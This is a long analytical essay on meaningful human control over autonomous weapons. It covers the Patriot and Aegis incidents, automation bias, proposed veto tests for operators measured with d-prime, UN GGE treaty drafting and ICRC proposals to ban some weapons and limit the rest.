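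The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, describes a long chain of failures. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, designed to cover models from around the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded one of the codes that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had little information about the wider air picture.

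The Patriot crew broke no rules. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the inquiry's words, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on how much the crew decided. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were then in automatic mode, in which they fire unless a human overrides them. The RAF summary says that the crew launched the missile, and CSET says that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. The RAF board had statements from American witnesses, so its version is probably more reliable. In that version, a human was in the loop and approved the shot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer's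 description of the Patriot as having a "man-in-the-loop (human) override". That description would have been accurate, but the override did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down.

Later in the war, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot unit shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Breaking Defense, this happened after the Army had introduced measures intended to put humans firmly in control.

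American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the campaign, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft. An operator who approved everything the computer proposed would have been right nine times out of eleven, a record that encourages trust. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by an advisory panel to the Pentagon, explains why the other two were hard to avoid. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriots engaged. If the software had mistaken just one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would have produced about two false targets in addition to the nine real ones. The panel found that the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended more oversight and control by operators.

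After the war, Major General Michael Vane was worried by operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory how the air-defence branch had got into this position. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports the laboratory's answer. Operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but this information never reached operators' training. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them. The training consisted of routine drills, and the branch often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

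The Tornado case is mixed evidence for automation bias as a psychological failing. The operators had hardly any information that contradicted the display, and a sceptical officer looking at the same screen might have fired too. Hawley warns against blaming them too much, because they did what the Army had taught them. The case is stronger evidence of an organisational failing, in which an army trains its people to defer to a machine and then describes them as its safeguard.

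### Aegis and the opposite mistake

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships as the Army's Patriot. Both systems can identify aircraft and missiles automatically, propose targets for a person to engage, or fire by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. In CSET's comparison, the Army and Navy use them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. The Navy has several qualified sailors identify each radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction.

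The Navy's scepticism did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian vessels, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress and expecting an attack, reported that it was military and descending.

A few accidents can't show which service has the better approach. The Vincennes, unlike the Patriot battery, was fighting ships at close quarters, so the cases differ in much more than the attitude to automation. But the Vincennes case does show that distrusting the machine isn't always safer, because the passengers would probably have lived if the crew had believed their computer.

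### Reports from Gaza and Iran

Lavender, software used by the Israeli army, is the most commonly cited example of human approval that meant nothing. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said the army had used it to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

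Kahn and colleagues accept that the army used Lavender to generate targeting recommendations, but think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's reporting in *The Washington Post*, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

If that is right, the danger came from a policy rather than the psychology of the officer at the screen. Suppose commanders decide to attack people whom the software identifies with a 10% chance of error. About ten of every hundred people the officers approve will be the wrong person, and an alert officer can reduce that number only with information the software didn't have. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standing procedures under which soldiers are told to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier who approves a target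 under such procedures may be obeying them rather than showing automation bias.

For the American war against Iran in 2026, there is better evidence about the speed of targeting than about human judgement. The US military has confirmed that it used AI tools. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg in March, in an article cited by Kahn and colleagues, that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively. Maven combines data from many sensors and helps staff find targets. It reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. In earlier work with Maven, an Army corps needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

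| Claim | Basis | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Israel used Lavender to propose people as targets | Officers' accounts; Kahn and colleagues accept it | Fairly strong, though the army describes the software differently |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds per target | Unnamed officers | Disputed; Kahn and colleagues think it likely wrong |
| The United States used AI in targeting in Iran | Military confirmation of AI tools; press reporting on Maven | Strong |
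| Maven cut the work from hours or days to minutes | Press reporting | Moderate |
| American officers approved targets in Iran without real judgement | An inference from the speed and number of strikes | Weak |

Reports of faster targeting don't show whether commanders give each target less thought. Software may save hours by collecting information that clerks used to chase by telephone, which leaves the commander as much time to think as before. It may also bring the commander so many targets that each one gets less thought. The cut in staff is more worrying, because some of the people an army no longer needs to find targets might have noticed that one of the targets was a school.

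### When people trust the machine too little

People also reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both did so in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed bad advice. That figure seems too high, because the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject some nine in ten of its correct recommendations. The count covers everyone who kept their first answer, probably including many who kept it because the AI agreed with them. The Vincennes incident is better evidence that aversion can kill people.

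Unaided people make many mistakes too. The cadets, who did much better than the public, got almost a quarter of the practice rounds wrong with no time limit, nothing hidden and no machine advice. A fair test of automation bias in weapons would compare the errors of people using software with the errors of people working alone. If officers approved 2 wrong targets in 100 with an aid and 6 without it, removing the aid to protect their judgement would triple the wrong approvals and put more people on the ground in danger.

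Researchers disagree about what training can do. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it cannot prevent automation bias. In the experiment with two-person crews, training about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The West Point results fit that pattern, since the test could detect only errors of commission. Training probably helps people question a machine's output, but there is much less reason to think it helps them notice what the machine has missed.

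Interface design also matters. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective interfaces make users engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. An interface could, for example, have the officer classify the vehicle before it shows the software's answer. Adding warnings does not always help. In 2009 the crew of Air France Flight 447 received a stall warning, but there were so many alerts that they struggled to recognise what was happening, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic.

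### What an approval proves

A rule that counts human approval as control does well on two of the three questions for judging a standard. Informed assessors will agree on whether somebody approved a target, and a log can prove it. But the rule excludes almost nothing, because an army can comply by having a person approve the targets that any software proposes. This sort of approval can also keep decision-support software outside paragraph 25.

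Human approval is a better check on the software when the person has information from another source. In the Pentagon's drone tests of June 2026, commanders rejected white pickups that the drones had proposed as targets, presumably because they could see what the vehicles were and knew where the area of operations ended. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had to check the system's conclusion mainly against its own display. A useful rule would therefore require an independent source of information and enough time to consult it. It would also require that operators know how the software tends to fail and can refuse a target without proving the machine wrong.

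International texts have so far mentioned the problem without going into that detail. The May 2025 draft of the UN text, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train personnel to understand what their systems can and cannot do. Both provisions are so general that a state could satisfy them with a single lecture.

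A rule should cover commanders as well as operators. If commanders choose how much error to accept from the software, that choice affects how many people are wrongly killed more than any single approval does, so a named person should take responsibility for it and give a written reason. The rule should not reward operators for refusing targets, because that would encourage the kind of distrust that helped to destroy Flight 655.

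Some operators can't get the information or time they need to check a target properly, such as a sailor with one second left before a ship's gun must fire at a very fast missile. It would be more honest to give their approval no weight. Limits on area, duration and the number of strikes work equally well whether the operator is alert, exhausted or distracted, so a weapon should have tighter limits if its operator can't properly check its targets.

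## Testing whether an operator is in control

An army can test whether an operator really checks targets, much as it tests the weapon. Under the December 2025 rolling text by the UN's GGE on LAWS, states should implement measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but the negotiators did not ask for such a test.

In September 2026, delegates argued about how strong that sentence should be. Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should" because it sees reducing bias as one of the precautions armies already have to take, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. The next day's draft replaced "as much as possible" with "as feasible". Britain and Switzerland worried that this weakened the clause. Norway couldn't see what the new word added, since "should" only encourages states and the old wording plainly didn't require the impossible. The United States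 then suggested having no qualifier, Britain agreed, and the chair dropped "as feasible" (United Nations). He left the rest of the clause open because the United States also wanted to tie it to compliance with IHL.

The public transcripts don't show whether the clause survived the informal talks that followed. When the chair summarized the adopted report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he mentioned "a broad range of risk mitigation measures" but did not name automation bias.

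What the clause has always left out matters more than the qualifier. If an army adds a warning light to its targeting screens, the clause doesn't specify how to measure whether operators now catch more of the software's errors, how many they have to catch, or who should check, so no army can fail to meet it. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, asked states to discuss where in the use of a weapon the bias would arise and what could prevent it.

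The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to military systems, has a similar weakness. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard this duty is to enforce, and argues that the act's focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness is also the wrong thing to require, because an officer can describe automation bias correctly and still approve a system's mistaken recommendation to strike a milk tanker.

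### Counting vetoes

A better test would show operators a series of targets nominated by the software, some right and some wrong. The operators would have the same video, maps and time limit as in service. The testers would know which nominations were wrong and record every approval and veto.

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, and two operators each judge 100 nominations. Operator A vetoes 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Operator B ignores what the nominations contain and vetoes 15% at random.

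| | Operator A | Operator B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations vetoed | 6 of 10 | 1.5 of 10 |
| Right nominations vetoed | 9 of 90 | 13.5 of 90 |
| Nominations approved | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 4 (4.7%) | 8.5 (10%) |

Both operators approve 85% of the strikes the machine proposes, so an inspector can't tell them apart from a log of approvals. But A's refusals roughly halve the proportion of strikes that would hit the wrong target, while B's leave it unchanged. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy warned the UN group about "performative" or "nominal" control like B's (GCSP (2024)). An inspector who looked only for signs of independence might judge B favourably, because B refuses 15% of the proposed strikes.

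Psychologists measure the difference between A and B with a number called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). The measure assumes that every nomination causes the operator some amount of doubt. Wrong nominations cause more doubt on average, but the amounts overlap, because a real rocket launcher may be half hidden and a milk tanker may look very like one. On a graph, the doubts about right nominations form one bell curve, and the doubts about wrong ones form another, centred on a higher level of doubt. The operator vetoes whenever the doubt passes a certain line. The usual calculation assumes that the curves have the same width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations (a measure of a bell curve's width).

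We can work out each peak's distance from the operator's line using the veto rates. A vetoes 10% of the right nominations, and the top 10% of any bell curve begins 1.28 standard deviations above the peak, so A's line is that far above the first peak. A vetoes 60% of the wrong nominations, which puts the line 0.25 standard deviations below the second peak. The peaks are 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 apart, so A's d′ is about 1.5. B vetoes 15% of both kinds, so B's line is the same distance above both peaks. The peaks therefore coincide, and B's d′ is zero.

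An operator can't raise d′ just by vetoing more often. Someone who vetoes 90% of everything catches 90% of the errors, but still has a d′ of zero. On the other hand, a good d′ doesn't guarantee that few errors get through, because that also depends on where the operator draws the line. If commanders press A to approve more targets, A might veto only the most doubtful ones:

| A's attitude | Right nominations vetoed | Wrong nominations vetoed | d′ |
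|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to veto | 2% | 30% | 1.5 |
| As before | 10% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Quick to veto | 20% | 76% | 1.5 |

A is equally perceptive in all three rows, but the reluctant A lets through 70% of the machine's errors. A pass mark should therefore set both a minimum d′ and a maximum share of errors let through. At the least, d′ must be clearly above zero, a requirement that is hard to sensibly oppose. How far above zero to set the minimum is a policy decision, since it depends on how many wrong strikes a government will tolerate and how many right ones it will give up.

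The test measures the system and its crew together. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had little information except a display that was wrong, so even alert operators would have scored badly. A low score may mean that the operator is careless or that the screen doesn't show what the operator needs to know. In either case, the army shouldn't count that person's approval as a safeguard.

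Testers could also vary the time limit. If A's d′ is 1.5 with a minute per target but almost zero with five seconds, the army has learned how much time this crew needs with this screen, which is more useful than a rule requiring "sufficient" time. Some nominations should be correctly identified targets that nobody should attack, such as a real launcher with an ambulance parked behind it. Testers should score these separately because they measure errors of omission.

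### How many errors a test needs

A test with ten wrong nominations is enough to tell A from B. Someone who vetoes 15% of nominations at random would catch six or more of the ten wrong ones only about once in 700 tests. It takes a longer test to show that an operator lets very few errors through.

Suppose the standard is that fewer than 10% of the machine's errors may get through, and the testers want 95% confidence that an operator meets it. An operator who misses 10% of errors has a 0.9 chance of catching any one error and a 0.9^n chance of catching n in a row. That chance is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. The testers can therefore pass an operator who catches all 29, since one who falls short of the standard would do so less than 5% of the time. They need 46 errors if they want to allow one miss, and 61 if they want to allow two.

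Good operators will often fail the short test. An operator who misses only 5% of errors, half the rate the standard allows, has a 23% chance of catching all 29. A test with 200 errors that allows up to 12 misses screens out bad operators about as well, and the same operator would pass it about 80% of the time.

An army whose crews keep failing the short test will be tempted to let them retake it. An operator who misses 10% of errors has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Testers must therefore report every attempt.

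The errors also have to differ. If all 29 are white pickups that the software took for military ones, the operator may learn to reject white pickups, and the test amounts to one error shown 29 times. Spreading the test over a unit also weakens it. If 29 operators judge one error each and catch them all, the unit's average is probably good enough, but nearly one in ten of its operators could still be approving everything.

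### Planted errors and rare ones

If the software makes one error in 100 nominations, an operator will see 29 errors in about 2,900 decisions. At 30 seconds each, that is 24 hours of uninterrupted work. If the software makes one error in 1,000, seeing 29 errors takes ten days of uninterrupted work. The better the software, the longer testers must wait to learn whether the operator is paying attention, so in practice they have to plant errors.

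However, planting errors changes how people behave. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, modelled on airport baggage screening, volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. A targeting officer who behaved the same way would pass a 10% standard in a test full of planted errors, then miss three times the permitted share in service. Judging a nomination is a different task from looking for a hidden object, so the drop in detection may differ in size, but there is no reason to expect it to vanish.

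Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target and has less effect on their ability to tell targets from other things. On the two curves, it mostly moves the line rather than the peaks. An operator's d′ from a test with planted errors may therefore predict performance in service better than the share of errors caught. It probably still overstates that performance, because a complacent officer looks less closely, which also pushes the peaks together.

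Airports deal with the problem by using software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards. An army could mix a few false nominations into the real ones at a headquarters where officers review proposed targets over hours or days. The system would have to block every approved fake before it reached a gun or an aircraft, and a failure to do so would be a disaster. Crews with very little time to act, such as those operating a ship's gun, should be tested this way only in exercises, because a sailor in action who suspects that an incoming missile is a test may hesitate for the one second available.

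### What armies and researchers measure now

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires demonstrations of human judgement before fielding. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds two ideas of control in the directive. One is control by design, which in practice means making the weapon reliable and predictable for its users. The other is a "finger on the button", the rule that a weapon must stop or check with an operator if it can't finish in the intended time.

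A weapon could satisfy both ideas without anyone counting vetoes. Suppose a drone is designed to ask for renewed permission every ten minutes, and it does. Engineers can confirm that the request appears on the screen and that the drone waits for an answer, but they would get the same result with operator B at the screen.

Some recent trials have come close to a veto test. According to press accounts, commanders in the Pentagon's June 2026 drone trials rejected some wrong targets, but calculating a catch rate also requires knowing how many wrong targets they accepted. The West Point experiment recorded how often cadets followed wrong advice, but about half of the advice was wrong, so they had far more reason for suspicion than an officer using good software would.

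Researchers have mostly tried to make control measurable by breaking it into parts. In a 2019 paper for NATO, Boardman and Butcher emphasised whether people can make informed choices in time to influence the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control* (2021), start from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's philosophical account and derive four properties that engineers can work on:

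- The system has an explicitly defined range of morally significant situations in which it should operate.
- The people and the AI represent the situation in appropriate and compatible ways.
- A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

These properties describe what to look for but include no threshold for passing. A veto test could provide evidence about two of them. Operator B has the authority to stop a strike but has not shown an ability to tell when to stop one, so an army that blames B for a wrong strike violates the third property. If a crew keeps approving the same kind of error, that suggests a mismatch the second property forbids, in which the software labels things as launchers that the crew would never call launchers.

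*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) gives a state's control over a cyber weapon a numerical score. The score is based on how well the state understands the weapon (weighted 0.25), can predict it (0.25), can override it (0.30), and can audit its decisions afterwards (0.10), and on how much time the state has to intervene (0.10).

The ratings for override are concrete enough to test. A weapon gets 0 if nobody can abort it, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Two assessors could test a drone with a radio jammer and quickly agree on its rating.

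Adding the parts together is a mistake, because a high total can hide a zero on one of them. A weapon that nobody can stop scores 0.70 if it gets full marks on everything else, while one that an operator can stop at any moment, but that nobody understands at all, scores 0.75. Most people would say that the second weapon's operator lacks control because they wouldn't know when to intervene. Setting a minimum for each part would avoid the problem. The paper calls its weights illustrative and reports finding no published study that establishes what they should be.

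### Combat, routine and training to the test

Tests are easier for operators than war is. Operators in a test have slept, nobody is shooting at them, and they know they are being watched. They also haven't spent four months approving targets that were nearly always right. Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence than passing one. A crew that can't tell right target nominations from wrong ones in a quiet room is unlikely to manage it under fire, although a few people do concentrate better when lives depend on it.

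Testers can narrow the gap by testing crews without warning, late in a night shift and again after months in service. If a crew's d′ falls from 1.5 at the end of training to 0.5 six months later, the army has measured the effect of routine. Tests cannot ethically reproduce the fear of combat, so commanders should leave a margin for it.

The UN delegates had a similar argument about testing the weapons themselves. Mexico wanted tests in conditions that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain asked for simulations only "when necessary", since other methods may sometimes establish how a weapon will perform. Stop Killer Robots doubted that realistic simulations reveal much about weapons other than the simpler, deterministic ones, which always do the same thing in the same situation.

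That doubt also applies to veto tests. The planted errors are ones that someone has thought of or that the software has already made, so a crew may pass and then meet a new kind of error. A software update can cause the same problem, because an operator who knows the old version's mistakes may trust the new version where it is weak. Testers should therefore tie each result to a software version and a type of terrain, and treat it as expired when either changes.

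A pass mark also gives armies a reason to train for the test. Crews could learn that planted vehicles have slightly sharper edges than real ones, or a unit could choose obvious errors. It would help to draw fresh errors from the software's recorded failures and to have people outside the unit choose them. Some training for the test is welcome, though, because crews who practise on hundreds of real mistakes by the software they will use learn how it fails, which nobody taught the Patriot crews of 2003.

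### When nobody approves the target

The crew of a radar-hunting munition approves nothing after launch, so testers can't measure the crew's control by counting vetoes. If control may be indirect, a standard based on vetoes would either fail all such weapons or not cover them.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the term "control" with "command." It describes control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and argues that it is paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then hold them back to meet that demand. *Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests that command might work through "advance control directives" that people draw up before a weapon is deployed. These are modeled on medical directives, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they later can't speak for themselves.

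A directive is only as good as its author's understanding of what the weapon will do, and testers can measure that understanding. They can give a battery commander the munition's specifications and a set of situations, such as an enemy radar switching off while the munition is diving, a decoy starting to transmit, or a civilian weather radar coming on near the edge of the area. The commander predicts whether the munition will attack in each one and what it will hit. The testers then run the same situations on the weapon's actual software, and a sample of them on a firing range, and compare the results with the predictions.

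The share of correct predictions can mislead in the same way as an approval rate. Suppose the munition attacks in 20 situations out of 100. A commander who always predicts that it will hold fire is right 80% of the time without understanding when it attacks. Another commander foresees 16 of the 20 attacks and wrongly predicts an attack in 8 of the other 80 situations. That commander is right 88% of the time, which looks only slightly better, but the second commander's d′ is 2.1, compared with zero for the first. The dangerous mistake is failing to foresee an attack, and the earlier arithmetic applies to it. If a commander foresees 29 attacks out of 29, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in ten would come as a surprise.

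A test like this would give a specific meaning to terms such as "predictable", which the UN delegates could only qualify. On 3 September, Türkiye told the group that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". Pakistan replied that it wasn't seeking absolute predictability, but that people can't anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. A speaker from the University of Nottingham said it was unclear what "adequately reliable" required, and proposed defining predictability as reliably anticipating a system's behaviour in foreseeable conditions of use. Under that definition, "adequately predictable" could mean that the share of attacks trained commanders fail to foresee is below a stated limit.

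It also matters whose predictions count. An earlier draft called for effects that are predictable and explainable "to those responsible for their use", and Human Rights Watch objected when that wording disappeared. The phrase meant that the effects should be predictable to the battery commander, rather than to the engineer who wrote the software and could predict them better. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) quotes a similar condition from the UN group's 2018 discussions, that operators know the weapon's characteristics and are assured that these suit the environment.

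Armies could take some of their test situations from UNIDIR. According to UNODA, the institute compiled realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons and ran four workshops on them for delegates during the September session. The scenarios come with questions about international humanitarian law, and an army could add the question of what its own weapon would do.

A commander may correctly predict that the munition will dive on a radar beside a farmhouse and launch it anyway, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good judgement. Launching the munition means approving a whole set of possible strikes, and testers can assess how commanders make that decision. They would give commanders a series of mission plans, including some that nobody should approve, such as a six-hour search over a town or a plan based on a map that omits a refugee camp shown in the latest photographs. For each of these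 plans, they would record who refuses it, who reduces the area or the time, and who approves it unchanged.

Lawyers would disagree about some plans, so the planted bad plans should be clear cases that a panel has agreed on beforehand. The test would also be slow. If a staff needs two hours to study each plan, testing one commander on 60 plans, 29 of them bad, takes 120 hours, or three working weeks. Most armies would probably settle for ten bad plans, which is too few to establish a 10% limit but enough to expose a commander who signs everything.

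## Making a rule precise and checking compliance

A commander who passes every test still has to know what the law forbids. If a treaty requires "suitable limits on duration", the commander decides what is suitable. Setting the same numerical limit for every weapon would not work either, but there are other ways to write a precise rule.

### What precision costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court does it for a standard afterwards, such as when it decides whether a particular driver took reasonable care. Until then, drivers have to guess. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, so they are most worthwhile for situations that arise often. People are also more likely to follow a requirement they can look up than one that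 a judge will spell out later.

Suppose experts need 1,000 working days to agree on limits for radar-hunting munitions. Without the limits, an army's planners and lawyers spend two days deciding whether each launch is acceptable. With them, they spend a tenth of a day. After about 530 launches, the limits would have saved more time than the experts spent on them. Ukraine has reportedly fired Hornets at a rate that would reach that number in less than a week. Raids to free hostages, however, are rare and no two are alike, so most of the work of writing detailed rules for them would be wasted.

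The calculation ignores mistakes. Every rule forbids some harmless conduct and allows some harmful conduct, which lawyers call over- and underinclusiveness. A one-hour limit, for example, forbids a munition from spending a second hour over empty sea but allows one that reaches a crowded street in ten minutes.

But Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. France's motorway speed limit is 130 km/h in dry weather and 110 km/h in rain, and both limits are precise. The variety of autonomous weapons is therefore an argument against a single number for all of them, but not against using numbers.

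Arms control differs from traffic law in two relevant ways. States at the CCW have to agree on every line by consensus, so a long list of limits gives each of them many chances to refuse. That favors a general standard, but standards become precise through court decisions. Judges who hear thousands of road accident cases gradually establish what reasonable care means, whereas very few military attacks ever reach a court. A standard for human control over weapons could therefore be as vague in twenty years as on the day states adopt it.

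### Bans on some weapons, limits on the rest

The two-tier approach bans the worst weapons and imposes a general duty of control on all others. The ICRC wants to ban only two categories, which its representative Laurent Gisel said "present the biggest risks" of violations, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

One proposed ban covers unpredictable weapons, whose effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC expects this category to include weapons that keep learning after activation and some swarms. The ban works as a standard because "sufficiently" leaves the threshold to judgment. Testing whether trained commanders can foresee a weapon's attacks would set that threshold.

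The other category is weapons that target people. The ICRC proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that otherwise use a target profile representing people. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans such mines.

The main reason is that a sensor can't interpret the signs that a person has surrendered or is wounded. The ICRC points out that the law recognises no single way to surrender. Some states regard a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to aim it. An army that sent out a swarm unable to recognise surrender or injury might also break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Stop Killer Robots adds that engineers can reduce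 bias in recognition software but not eliminate it, so the errors would fall most heavily on groups that already suffer discrimination.

One objection is that artillery shells can't recognise surrender either, though a gunner can stop firing when someone raises a white flag. That reply is convincing for a munition that searches for hours, but less so for a gun that covers an empty border strip for a few minutes while a soldier watches the screen.

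Another objection is that machines might one day behave better than soldiers. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, discuss the roboticist Ronald Arkin's suggestion that robots could follow the laws of war more closely because they feel no fear or anger and can be slower to shoot. Arkin also expected "daunting problems" in getting machines to tell targets apart. If engineers solved them, a ban would keep the better weapon out of use until states amended it. That drawback is real but speculative, and the ban would prevent harm in the meantime.

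Some armies already want autonomous weapons that target people. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a robotic sentry gun on the border with North Korea, can reportedly operate fully autonomously. The ICRC bases its proposed ban partly on armies' current use of autonomous weapons against objects, and says a ban would work best before anti-personnel versions exist. It may be too late for that, since drones reportedly chose and killed soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. Even so, the ban would rule out weapons that some armies want, which the general duty of control may not do.

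A ban on target profiles that represent people would be fairly easy to apply, because the target profile shows what the weapon looks for. The hard cases are profiles of things people carry or ride. A munition that homes on handheld radios targets an object, but anyone who launches it expects to hit the person holding the radio. Lawyers could argue about whether such a profile "represents" a person. A munition that looks for tanks would be outside the ban, although it may kill the crew.

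For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to limit targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and to allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The last condition would prohibit the munition from searching farmland that contains two villages. But it may be too strict, because even a single barn is a civilian object, and few places other than open sea, desert and cleared ground would qualify.

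The July 2026 draft at the UN contained no ban on targeting people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) urged states to add one during treaty negotiations. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia reportedly objected in November even to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in the mandate for further talks, and they disappeared overnight.

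### A strict default with listed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini would start with strict control over every weapon and let states agree on exceptions. They use a scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
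4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
5. Software does all of this with no human involvement after activation.

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception for that weapon and that use. These exceptions would be "bridge rules", if-then statements about what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in sufficiently structured surroundings, then level 4 is enough. A ship's gun would qualify. A weapon that attacks people in a desert or on the high seas, where there are no civilians, could operate at level 3, because the person approving the target can check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. Loitering, learning and swarming are reasons for stricter control. Level 5, which includes the two-hour search over farmland, is generally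 unacceptable.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single level of human control for all weapons. They think the Dutch government's view, that commanders can exercise enough control while planning an attack, is too permissive where civilians may appear unexpectedly. Supervision doesn't work for every weapon either, since attacks may become too fast for the supervisor to follow.

A strict default changes who benefits from deadlock. At present, a state that blocks agreement on a limit keeps its freedom of action. Under a strict default, blocking an exception would leave the strict rule in force, so states that want a weapon would have a reason to propose precise conditions for it. But those states would first have to accept the default. A rival could also block a reasonable exception out of spite, so a treaty would need to include obvious exceptions, such as ship defences, from the start.

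The exceptions can make the rule vague again. Two assessors may disagree about whether a harbour is "sufficiently structured", and level 3 depends on an approval that automation bias can make worthless. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggest a more exact condition for defensive weapons. Where a person has time to react, the system should wait for a decision and fire without one only when waiting longer would be unsafe. The time for a decision would then vary with the missile's speed, but the rule would stay the same and would not depend on a vague word such as "sufficiently".

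Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that an armed force can accept a strict default. The missile could search for targets inside a "kill box" its operator had drawn. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an early version that worked only in this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser. But British aircraft there faced no serious jamming or air defences. An air force fighting Russia might not accept the same restriction.

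States could also write a separate limit for each type of weapon, perhaps deriving them all from one ceiling on expected false matches. Manufacturers would then have a reason to choose the most lenient category. A drone that can loiter, join a swarm and lie in wait on a road like a mine fits three categories, so the strictest of their limits would have to apply. States would also need to cover weapons nobody foresaw, which they could do with a strict default limit.

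### Treaties that used numbers

Weapons law already contains numerical limits. Under Amended Protocol II, the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, at most 10% of the anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

Testing the whole mine against the second limit would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Fewer trials are needed if its mechanisms are tested separately. The protocol requires two, one that blows the mine up and a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down. If the first fails 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, one mine in 1,000 stays live. About 300 trials of the backup without a failure are enough to support the 1% figure. Rules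 for autonomous weapons could copy this approach by requiring, say, both a flight boundary and a separate timer.

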